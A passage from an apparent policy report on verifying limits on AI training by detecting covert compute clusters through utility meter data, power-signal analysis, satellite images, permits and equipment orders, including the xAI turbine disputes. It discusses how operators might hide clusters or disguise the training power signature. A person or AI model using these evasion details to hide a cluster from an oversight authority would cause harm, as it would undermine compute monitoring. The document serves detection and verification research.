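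An island with its own meter would still stand out because it runs so steadily. Parshall checked buildings that average more than 50 kW and found that, in a collection of real meter readings, only 6 of 796 had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. In a nationally representative model of 492,000 buildings, the equivalent of seven or eight did.

If the first rate held across all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 places to visit, compared with about 14 at the second rate. The real readings came from a convenience sample, so the first rate may not be typical. Parshall also left out metered sites that are not buildings, such as pumping stations, some of which may run day and night. But even 7,000 visits would be feasible for a national authority, since OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

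Parshall also examined whether instruments further up the grid could detect an island when it switches on. Measurements from the Caltech campus suggest that they often could at night, when a 26 kW jump is seven to eight times the usual fluctuation. During the day, ordinary equipment causes jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which can hide the island. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removes much of this noise and makes the island detectable. Parshall had no data from the protective relays that utilities use at the start of each distribution line, so the method's precision on an ordinary utility's equipment is unknown.

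An island is harder to detect when it is inside a larger business and shares its meter. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the island, since the island would noticeably change a smaller business's meter readings. On this basis, about 235,000 US sites could host a 16-chip island. Meter readings cannot show which of them do, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years. The table gives the results by the total number of calculations in the training run, for an evader limited only by computing capacity.

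| Calculations in the run | 16-chip islands | Inspections a year | 2,048-chip islands | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Small islands have more possible hosts, but a large training run needs so many islands that inspectors soon find one. The smallest run is therefore the hardest to catch. In a worst case where small islands can be hidden in much larger hosts, the numbers rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 inspections a year. All these figures assume that inspectors recognize an island whenever they visit the right site. If they recognized it only half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

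The evader would also have to maintain the equipment without drawing attention to it. Parshall expects each 16-chip island to need a technician about once a year, so 131 islands would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might notice the equipment.

The two-year window assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. At today's pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months would be pointless, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A company trying to keep up would therefore need a larger cluster, which is harder to hide. A run of 10²⁷ calculations needs about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW if it can take two years, but over 100,000 H100s and about 170 MW if it must finish in four and a half months.

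Even the slower version could be hidden in only a few places. Parshall found only about fifty US industrial sites large enough to conceal 32 MW behind their own consumption, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor factories. An authority could inspect all fifty, so it would not need to know which had ordered extra chillers.

Supplier reports would not help much with small islands either. A 16-chip island can use ordinary air conditioning, and even one with 2,048 chips draws about 3.3 MW, too little to justify cooling towers. Where a government trusts its own meters and the cluster uses grid power, random inspections may be a better use of resources than a new reporting requirement for equipment makers.

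### Recognizing training in the power signal

Load factor cannot distinguish a cluster that trains models from one that serves customers steadily, but more frequent power readings might. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The site's power use therefore rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second. Serving customers, or inference, involves a changing mix of requests and should not produce this pattern.

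Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this ripple. The ripple's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency loses it. They used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a drifting signal. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

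They also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If the authority instead judged each five-minute period separately, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day contains 288 such periods. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model while using the disguise.

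These results come entirely from simulated power data, including a model of inference that Kimpson and colleagues built. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. The detector needs at least two readings a second, but a commercial smart meter typically stores one every 15 minutes or every hour, so an authority would have to install its own meter on the site's power supply. The method is therefore useful for checking what a known cluster is doing or investigating a suspicious site, but not for searching a national database of electricity bills.

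### Power that bypasses the utility

Parshall does not cover electricity generated off the grid, which is the largest gap in utility records. A cluster that runs entirely on its own turbines may not appear in those records, and one that also has a grid connection may show the utility only part of its demand. For example, a 100 MW site that generates 80 MW itself could look like a 20 MW customer.

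Data center developers are quickly adding their own power plants to run clusters. In October, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted over 100 gigawatts (GW) of such plants announced, up from about 90 GW in June (Thomas, 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*). Over the same months, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled.

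Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 177 GW of planned gas capacity. Both counts date from October, so growth cannot explain the difference, but their definitions probably do. Cleanview counts behind-the-meter generation, while the Better Data Center Project counts "bring your own power", meaning any dedicated primary supply that a data center secures instead of relying solely on utilities. That definition seems broad enough to include a plant that serves one data center but delivers the power over the grid, and it may also include plans that developers have filed but not announced. This explanation is an inference, because neither organization compares its figure with the other's. Both totals include projects that may never go ahead.

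For detection, it matters most whether the power goes through a utility's meter. If a dedicated plant delivers power over the grid, the grid operator has records of it. The operator may have none for a behind-the-meter plant, although the gas company would normally meter the plant's fuel. Better Data Center Project estimates that about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power, or 2.5 GW, will come from behind-the-meter gas. If other developers are similar, utility records would still cover most of their demand but could miss individual sites completely.

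New rules could narrow the gap for sites that keep a grid connection. FERC wants to limit how much of their own generation large customers can subtract from the demand used to calculate their transmission charges. It also wants customers beside a power plant to pay for some grid services based on their total demand, even when they take no power from the grid. Grid operators would need to know that total to bill them. Sites with no grid connection would not be billed, so operators would not need to know their demand.

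Some industrial sites that generate their own power are easier to check. If a factory diverted electricity to a hidden cluster, it would have to export less power to the grid, manufacture less or generate more power. Parshall points out that grid operators meter exports and that US power plants report their generation monthly.

Private researchers can already find a lot of information about turbines. Cleanview's tracker covers more than 100 gas plants built for data centers and lists the manufacturer, model and number of generating units, along with each plant's location, status and air permit. Thomas says that one of the country's largest operating plants of this kind, at Novva's campus in West Jordan, Utah, has received almost no media attention. Turbine makers' reports would therefore duplicate much of what a government could buy from Cleanview about openly developed sites. They would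 add more about a plant whose developer had avoided leaving documents such as air permits, or had misstated the plant's purpose.

### Who can obtain these records

A government can require its own utilities to hand over connection requests and meter readings. In the US, according to Parshall, commercial customers have weaker constitutional protection against searches than households do, and officials can use administrative warrants. But the records are spread across many utilities, and rules such as the sharing ban in the Texas bill could prevent an AI authority from getting them unless lawmakers made an exception. The authority would also have to match them with ownership records to find out who is behind each applicant.

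A foreign verifier has much less data to work with. If it were monitoring the US, it could read any data that grid operators publish under FERC's proposals, or subscribe to a tracker such as Cleanview's. The US would have no equivalent source in a country that keeps its grid records secret. Even if that country agreed to share its meter data, the verifier would have to trust the utility, which the state may control. Parshall's estimates apply only to domestic monitoring with trusted measurements. A verifier could avoid relying on the utility by installing its own meter, as Kimpson and colleagues propose, but only at a site it already knew about and had permission to enter.

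## What construction permits and satellite images reveal

Satellites can photograph a site without permission from its operator or its government, so images cover places where utility records aren't public. Permits add facts that images can't show, such as the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, but only where officials require permits and publish them.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

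Epoch AI's search for a data center usually starts with written sources. Its researchers learned from the New York Times, for example, that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When the researchers can't find a site in images, they use AI tools to look for a document that gives a more precise address.

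Three features together distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof, and look like boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators form rows of plain rectangular units beside the building.
- A substation stands nearby. In the US it usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China a building often encloses it.

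The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

The next step is to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI divides the total cooling capacity by the cooling overhead to get the computing power, as described earlier, and then calculates:

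total site power = computing power × peak power ratio

The peak power ratio is the maximum power of the whole site divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

For example, the Google building in Omaha mentioned earlier has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's standard conversions (3 gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, and 4,396 watts per ton), that comes to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate.

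The towers remove more heat than the computers alone produce, but less than the whole site's power, so the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2. The building's computers therefore draw between 175 and 210 MW. At the ratio given earlier for the whole Omaha site, that is about 147,000 to 177,000 H100-equivalents.

### How accurate and complete the results are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. The estimates may be less accurate at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the cooling model using reference figures from sites it had already studied.

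Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts.

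A factor of 1.4 is probably accurate enough for most enforcement decisions. The make of chip matters more, because it can change a site's computing capacity by a factor of about seven.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the hub's coverage had roughly tripled to the 46% given earlier, so much of the original gap presumably came from a lack of time and staff rather than difficulty seeing the sites.

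The 46% figure is too high to use as a baseline detection rate for covert sites, because almost nobody was hiding the sites in this database. But a government could search harder than Epoch AI, which has also mostly left out sites that opened before 2024.

The 46% is also a share of computing capacity, not of sites. Suppose the world had one cluster of 460,000 H100-equivalents and 54 clusters of 10,000 each. An analyst who found only the largest cluster would have found 46% of the capacity but fewer than 2% of the sites.

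### What permits disclose

Air permits are usually the most informative, because diesel generators and gas turbines pollute. An application normally gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, so it provides a second estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is less reliable for the largest AI data centers, where backup capacity increasingly falls well below peak demand.

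The name on a permit may reveal little about who is behind a project. The South Carolina Department of Environmental Services' *Response to Comments on Air Quality* concerns a "High Performance Compute Center" in Spartanburg. That phrase makes the building's purpose clear, but the applicant's name, Valara Holdings, doesn't indicate who will use the computers.

Water permits can name the company using the water even when another company is the applicant. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) describes a plant in Memphis that would treat up to 13.5 million gallons of sewage a day for use as cooling water. The applicant is CTC Property LLC, but the fact sheet lists xAI as one of three customers, along with a power station and a steel mill. Because the three customers share the supply, the total does not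 show how much heat xAI's chips produce. The department received the application in February 2025, when the cluster had already been running for months.

Building permits generally give a structure's address, size and declared use. A covert operator could declare a false use, and a reviewer checking fire exits would have little reason to doubt it. Other local records sometimes help, such as the tax agreement that Epoch AI used for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas.

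Local governments differ in what they publish, so a permit may not be online. Plans also change after approval. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, so an authority relying on the permits would have expected the computing capacity too early.

Still, a covert operator that wants to install generators must either apply for a permit, which creates a public record, or install them without one and break a second law. Installing them without a permit is risky if regulators check, but xAI's experience in Memphis suggests that they may not check for a long time.

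### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced xAI's first large cluster, Colossus, on June 5, 2024. Residents noticed when the company began installing gas turbines shortly afterward. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit that represents opponents of the project, asked the county health department for the permits. A county attorney replied on August 1 that there were no applications for construction or operating permits at the address, according to the center's *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024).

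By late August, the center had counted at least 18 turbines in satellite images. The four largest were rated at 16 MW each, and their model was visible from the edge of the property. News reports put the other 14 at 2.5 MW each, which would bring the total for all 18 to about 100 MW. The 2.5 MW figure came from a social media user's reading of satellite images, and nobody had confirmed it.

The dispute was about whether xAI needed permits. Fortune (2025) reports that officials cited an exemption for turbines that run for up to 364 days. US law exempts some engines that stay at a site for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that the exemption excludes any turbine covered by federal emission standards, which apply above a heat input of 10 million British thermal units an hour. Each of the 16 MW turbines uses about 155 million an hour.

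In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center had the site photographed from an aircraft and counted 35. The center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* lists the pictures under April 9, while the Federation of American Scientists dates one of them to March 31, so the center probably published them some days after the flight. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the turbines were running. On April 24, a thermal camera on a second flight showed more than 30 in operation.

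| Date | Official record | Turbines in images |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No application | At least 18 on site |
| April 2025 | Application for 15 | 35 on site, over 30 running |
| October 2025 | Permit for 15 | 12 on site |

In June 2025, the center formally notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. The center says xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit. On July 2, the county approved the 15 turbines. The Tri-State Defender reports that they would have equipment to limit nitrogen oxides. The center appealed the approval, but the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot in December.

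The Federation of American Scientists gives a different account, in which xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then exceeded the limit. The county attorney's reply rules this out for the summer of 2024, and according to the center's timeline, xAI applied in January 2025 and received approval in July. When the aircraft photographed 35 turbines, xAI had no permit for any of them. The Federation also says aerial images first revealed the turbines, but residents had seen them the previous summer, and the center had already counted 18 from satellite images.

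The images were still valuable because they showed that the official figures and the mayor's claim were wrong. But xAI had already announced the site publicly, so the case is poor evidence that images would reveal a cluster nobody knew about. The county could have learned how many turbines were on site from the suppliers' delivery records, without a flight, but not how many were running.

A similar sequence followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in July 2025 to power a second cluster, Colossus 2. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the first public sign of turbines without permits was neighbors' noise complaints in November. The NAACP later alleged in a lawsuit that xAI installed turbines there between August and December and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity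 of at least 495 MW.

The state regulator knew about the plan by July 2025. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator told xAI that month that the turbines would need no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. An AI authority that could read the regulator's letters would have learned of a large new power plant about four months before the public did, but it would have found nothing by searching only for permits.

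In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator maintained that its exemption still applied, then in March approved a permit for 41 turbines. On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". xAI had argued that it relied on the regulator's view, but the judge held that this view did not bind the court. The lawsuit continues. If the ruling stands, companies will find it harder to build large power plants without creating a permit record.

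### Tracking a known site and finding a new one

The Federation of American Scientists argues that ordinary optical images are better for tracking the construction of known data centers than for finding unknown ones. Its example of tracking is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the data center's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

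The earliest Ajman image, from May 2024, is more relevant to covert sites. It shows two fenced construction yards five months before the announcement. An analyst could have seen that construction was under way, but not that the result would be a data center. The cooling equipment that would identify it as one normally arrives late in construction, so images taken early enough to give a long warning often don't show what the building is for.

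Epoch AI is more optimistic, saying it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that large clusters need. This seems right for an analyst who is already looking at the correct building. The Federation's doubts are about finding that building, since data centers can look too generic to pick out when nobody knows where to search. In Mississippi, a news report had narrowed the search to one county and named the company, whose buildings Epoch AI already knew how to recognize. A covert operator would try to prevent that kind of lead.

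The Federation's doubts about cost apply less to governments. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The US has about 9.1 million square kilometers of land, so imaging all of it once would cost around $140 million even at the lowest price. A government could instead use free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite to spot cleared land, and pay for sharper ones only at those places. Sentinel-2's 10-meter resolution is enough to show a new building site, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

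That approach would produce a long list of warehouses, factories and housing estates that somebody would have to check. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, because it would need many training images and a way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Distinguishing the buildings looks harder than getting the images, since a factory can also have fans, generators and a substation. A second source would be most useful here, because a lead that narrowed the search from a country to a county would make the images much more effective.

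The Federation also mentions that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Power has proved easier to estimate than they expected, though the results are still rough. For Colossus, estimates from the cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, while the local utility gave the planned supply as 300 MW. The substations led to a closer figure. The utility had published the capacity of one substation, and the Federation inferred that a newer one of similar size would also supply about 150 MW, which the utility's later statements confirmed.

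### What thermal images add

Optical images show which equipment is on a site, and thermal images can show whether it is running. In Memphis, optical images showed 35 turbines, and thermal images showed more than 30 in use. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that in Southaven in January 2026, a thermal camera on a drone showed 15 turbines running without permits, out of 27 on the site. State records that Floodlight obtained showed that 18 had run since at least November. The counts of 15 and 18 are compatible because the camera recorded only the turbines that were hot during the flight.

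Drones and aircraft need access to a country's airspace, so a foreign verifier would have to use satellites. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company says it can detect a data center starting up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and identify which parts of a substation are carrying power. An authority could use these images to learn when a suspicious building had begun to operate, which an optical image of a finished site usually doesn't show.

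These are a vendor's claims to investors, and some look exaggerated. SatVu promises continuous monitoring regardless of weather, but clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light, and the company launched only its second satellite in March 2026. Its example image shows a bitcoin mine in Texas, whose machines turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. Thermal images can therefore help distinguish a data center from a warehouse that gives off little heat, but not from a cryptocurrency mine.

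### Sites that images can miss

Both Epoch AI and the Federation work mainly on very large sites. The Federation limits its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Even one such site could hold a lot of computing. By the ratios given earlier, a covert cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need about 200 MW with actual H100s but only 28 MW with NVIDIA's Rubin chips. As chips improve, more of the clusters that matter will fall below the size at which anyone has shown that satellite images work well.

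Some large buildings also lack the most useful clue, visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, although their cooling towers are outside. Epoch AI expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack, which would make detection easier at the largest sites first.

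Satellite images may not reveal a cluster in a reused industrial building. xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory, so there was no new roof or cleared field. The turbines, chillers and substations that xAI added outside were easy to see, but a smaller cluster might need few additions. An old factory may already have a substation and cooling towers, so images from before and after could look almost the same.

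An underground site would hide the main building and possibly the backup generators. It would still produce heat, and its excavation, power lines and ventilation openings would probably be visible from above. It is less certain that an analyst would connect these with AI, because mines and military bunkers have them too. A thermal image might show where the heat comes out, but the bitcoin mine that SatVu imaged doesn't test this because it is above ground.

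Finding a building does not show what equipment is inside it. The Federation suggests that images of unfinished foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but they would not identify the chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner and the opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses NVIDIA's B200. That method fails when the owner is unknown, which is likely at a covert site.

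## What equipment order records reveal that the other sources do not

Order records should help most when a supplier receives an order for a cluster before there is anything to photograph, or when the site never connects to the grid. In other cases, much of what they contain also appears in a connection request or a permit.

| Field | Baseline sources | Order record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Connection request, permit application, first image | Reservation, firm order, shipment | New if the order comes first or nobody files a request |
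| Buyer | Applicant's name | Buyer of record and payer | Buyer mostly duplicate, payer new, user unreliable |
| Destination | Address on the request or permit, building in the image | Delivery address | New for sites without paperwork, unreliable until shipment |
| Capacity | Requested peak demand, generator ratings, estimates from cooling units | Maker's rating for each item | Mostly duplicate, new for off-grid power and indoor cooling |
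| Technical specification | Visible equipment, designs attached to some permits | Model, voltage, configuration | New, but rarely specific to AI |
| End use | Applicant's description | Buyer's description | Unreliable |

The delivery address is more reliable for some equipment than for others. A data center's transformer can weigh several hundred tons, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), so whoever delivers it has to know its real destination. A chiller is much easier to move to another site after the maker delivers it.

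The payer's name in an order record may be more useful than the buyer's. The buyer is often a contractor or a company formed for one project, as is the applicant on a building permit. Manufacturers want payment before they reserve a production slot, and neither permits nor satellite images show where that money came from.

Equipment ratings are exact, but they don't measure the site's load. A site that must keep running when a transformer fails buys a spare, so three 50 MW transformers might serve a 100 MW cluster. If there is a connection request, its peak demand figure is a better guide to the load.

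The stated end use has little value alone, because a buyer can easily write a false one. It becomes more useful when an official can compare it with other declarations. If a chiller order describes a cold store and the building permit describes a furniture warehouse, at least one of them is wrong.

### When the order comes first

Shortages have made equipment orders an unusually early signal. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, reported in the trade journal Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers, the large units used in substations, and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of long-distance lines. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and Global Data Center Hub still gave 128 weeks as the current figure about a year later, in the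 summer of 2026, so the true wait may have changed. PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026) put the wait for the largest units at up to four years. Switchgear takes less time, 44 weeks on average in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), although The Next Web reports that some suppliers have effectively sold out through 2028.

The three largest gas turbine makers quote waits of about three to five years. Siemens Energy's wait is about three years, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). A Mitsubishi Power executive describes five-year delivery times in *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026). *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova, the largest of the three by backlog, was taking reservations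 for delivery in 2031.

The table places these waits on a timeline for an illustrative 100 MW site. It assumes two years of construction (Global Data Center Hub's figure), an eight-month wait for chillers, and heavy equipment that arrives six months before start-up. The long grid queue lasts four years, as it now does in several major markets. The short queue allows a year for review, which is PJM's aim, and a year to build the connection.

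| Signal (months before start-up) | Long grid queue | Short grid queue | Off-grid turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine reservation or order | None | None | 42 to 66 |
| Connection request | 48 | 24 | None |
| Main transformer reservation or order | 35 | 35 | 35, if needed |
| Air permit application, land clearing | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Switchgear order | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Chiller order | 14 | 14 | 14 |
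| Delivery, cooling units visible from above | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Start-up, heat in thermal images, meter readings | 0 | 0 | 0, without a utility meter |

For a site on the grid, the connection request comes before the transformer order if the connection queue is longer than about three years. Otherwise the transformer order comes first, by eleven months in the table's second case. Order records will therefore become more valuable as an early warning if regulators shorten the queues while transformer factories stay fully booked.

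That advantage depends on who buys the transformer. Gordon (2026) notes in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* that each utility orders equipment built to its own specifications. A developer can reserve factory time before contacting the utility, but probably cannot settle the final design. If the utility buys the transformer, it will normally do so after the customer has asked for power, so the order will not reveal the project earlier than the utility's records do.

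For an off-grid site, the turbine order comes 18 to 42 months before anyone clears land. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova in about 2024 for a power plant near Pecos, Texas, when it had no customer, no final board approval and no finished design. In June 2026, Chevron announced that the plant would supply about 2.67 GW to a Microsoft data center for twenty years. First power is due in 2028, and Chevron says the plant will run separately from the regional grid. A supplier report in 2024 would have given four years' notice of a very large power plant, but it would have named an oil company as the buyer and could not have identified Microsoft as the user, because Microsoft had not yet signed.

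A company that leases or buys existing turbines avoids the wait for new ones to be built. xAI began installing turbines in Memphis shortly after its cluster became public, far sooner than a new factory order would allow. The manufacturer's order record for existing equipment may be years old and name a different buyer, so a reporting requirement would have to cover resellers and leasing companies to catch these deals.

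The delivery date does not show when equipment will start running either. According to Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*, manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, which crews install later on site. An authority that expected operation to begin soon after delivery would send its inspectors too early.

Order records would lose most of their lead over satellite images if the shortages ended. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that four years ago the wait for a transformer was about six months. With a wait that short, the developer in the table could order transformers a year before start-up, when the land had already been bare for a year. Gordon expects the transformer shortage to last through 2030, so a reporting requirement that took several years to enact could miss much of the period when it would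 give the most warning.

### Orders that never become sites

The shortages that lead buyers to order early also make their orders less certain. Buyers now pay GE Vernova for a slot reservation, a place in the production schedule, before they know exactly what they need. The company had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, of which 53 GW was firm orders and 63 GW was reservations (Turbomachinery International, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). In the first quarter, reservations made up 19 of the 21 GW that customers signed for, according to Global Data Center Hub.

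At the company's planned output of 20 GW a year, the firm orders would fill its factories for less than three years. Reservations extend the queue to nearly six years. Some of them may never result in power plants, but buyers do convert many to firm orders, including 10 GW in the second quarter.

The Next Web reports that analysts suspect some of the backlog is double-ordering, where a buyer books capacity with several suppliers for one project. Some utilities also reserve factory slots long before a project is approved, and by some analyses, up to half of planned US data center projects have slipped or been cancelled. Grid operators have the same problem with speculative connection requests, as described earlier, and the two sources can mislead an authority together. For example, a developer who asks three utilities for power and books transformers for each location creates six records for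 at most one cluster.

An authority could ask suppliers for a report at each stage of a purchase instead of one report per order. The reservation would give the earliest date, the firm order would give the specification, and the shipment would give the address. Officials would start watching a buyer when it made a reservation, but wait for a shipment before looking for a site. They would also need reports of transfers, because a company that takes over another buyer's place in the queue gets its equipment years sooner than its own first order would suggest.

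Stockpiled equipment may be used long after it is delivered. A utility may keep a spare transformer in a yard for years and then move it to wherever one fails. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve of transformers would be very difficult to create because utilities' designs differ so much, but recommends helping small utilities join programs that share spare equipment. Gordon also supports simpler, more uniform designs, and the researchers in Tuddenham's article want transformers to be interchangeable. Both changes would help the grid, but they would also make transformers easier to redirect, so the original order would reveal less about where a transformer ends up.

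### What each type of equipment indicates

Gas turbines are the most promising equipment to report because few companies make or buy them. GTW's *Gas Turbine Market Forecast* covers 14 makers, and three of them, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, account for two-thirds of the market for gas plants under construction, according to Blackridge Research's *Global Top 15 Gas Turbine Manufacturers 2026*. GE Vernova has about 100 customers for its gas power equipment, in 25 countries, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), which relies on reporting by Datacenter Dynamics.

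A turbine order also has a fair chance of being for a data center. About 20% of those 100 buyers operate data centers, and *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) links roughly 25% of Siemens Energy's gas turbine order book to data centers. GE Vernova's figure probably understates the connection, since Chevron would count among the other 80%. Still, most turbines are for other uses, and an ordinary turbine's specification doesn't show whether it will power a cluster, a factory or a town.

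A turbine's size is a weak clue to whether it is meant for a data center. Power Magazine reports that data centers mostly compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW and leave the largest to other buyers, though Chevron's order is an exception. Bigica adds that sites with behind-the-meter generation use aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, and industrial models that start quickly and can be added one at a time.

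Smaller machines are harder to track. Orders for turbines below 20 MW reached a record in 2025, and gas-burning piston engines are becoming more popular. A 100 MW site could run on two 50 MW turbines or on forty 2.5 MW turbines, the size that news reports gave for most of the early turbines in Memphis. A reporting threshold of 20 MW per machine would not cover any of the forty unless suppliers had to add up orders by buyer and address. Engines also have many more lawful buyers, including hospitals and factories that want backup power.

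Orders for large transformers are weaker evidence of a site's purpose because the buyers include utilities, heavy industry, and wind and solar farms. US demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the surge to renewable projects, each of which needs one. Tuddenham reports that data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the expected US shortfall in grid equipment, but this figure does not measure their share of transformer buyers.

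Large transformers are relatively easy to trace. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that distribution transformers, the small units near homes and businesses, make up nearly 98% of US demand by number. An authority could ignore those and track the few large ones. Manufacturers build most large transformers for a particular customer, and a unit designed for one substation may not suit another, which limits where a buyer can divert it. Imports make up most of the US supply, so a reporting requirement would have to cover importers as well as American factories.

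Switchgear is a poor first clue because almost every large building and power plant needs it, and many firms sell it. A switchgear order could help confirm a suspicion, for example by showing that a supposed warehouse will distribute 100 MW among its halls. But according to the table's timeline, land clearing would already be visible by then.

Small chiller orders are also weak evidence, because small clusters use the same models as hospitals and hotels. An order for 100 MW of cooling is much more unusual, and a factory or cold store that placed one should be able to explain why. Chiller orders also come several months before the units appear in satellite images. However, the specification shows only that a site needs cooling, not what produces the heat. Equipment that pumps liquid to metal plates on chips would be much stronger evidence of AI, since few other buildings use it, but including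 it would extend the reporting duty to another group of suppliers.

Some new electrical products do point toward large computing sites. GE Vernova is developing two with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. One is a solid-state transformer, which changes voltage with electronics and can control power flow more closely than a conventional transformer. The other is an uninterruptible power supply that works at medium voltage, before the power reaches the building's smaller transformers. In July, the company expected its first orders for solid-state transformers in 2027. By early November, ServerNews had reported an order from one hyperscaler for a 6 MW unit and an agreement with another for the power supplies.

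A 100 MW site would need about 17 transformers of that size, and for now an order for 17 would almost certainly come from a data center. A covert operator can avoid leaving this clue by buying conventional equipment instead. The clue should also weaken over time as solid-state transformers gain more lawful buyers. Gordon recommends public funding to demonstrate them in data centers and other suitable places, which would add to those buyers.

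### Why national totals are too coarse

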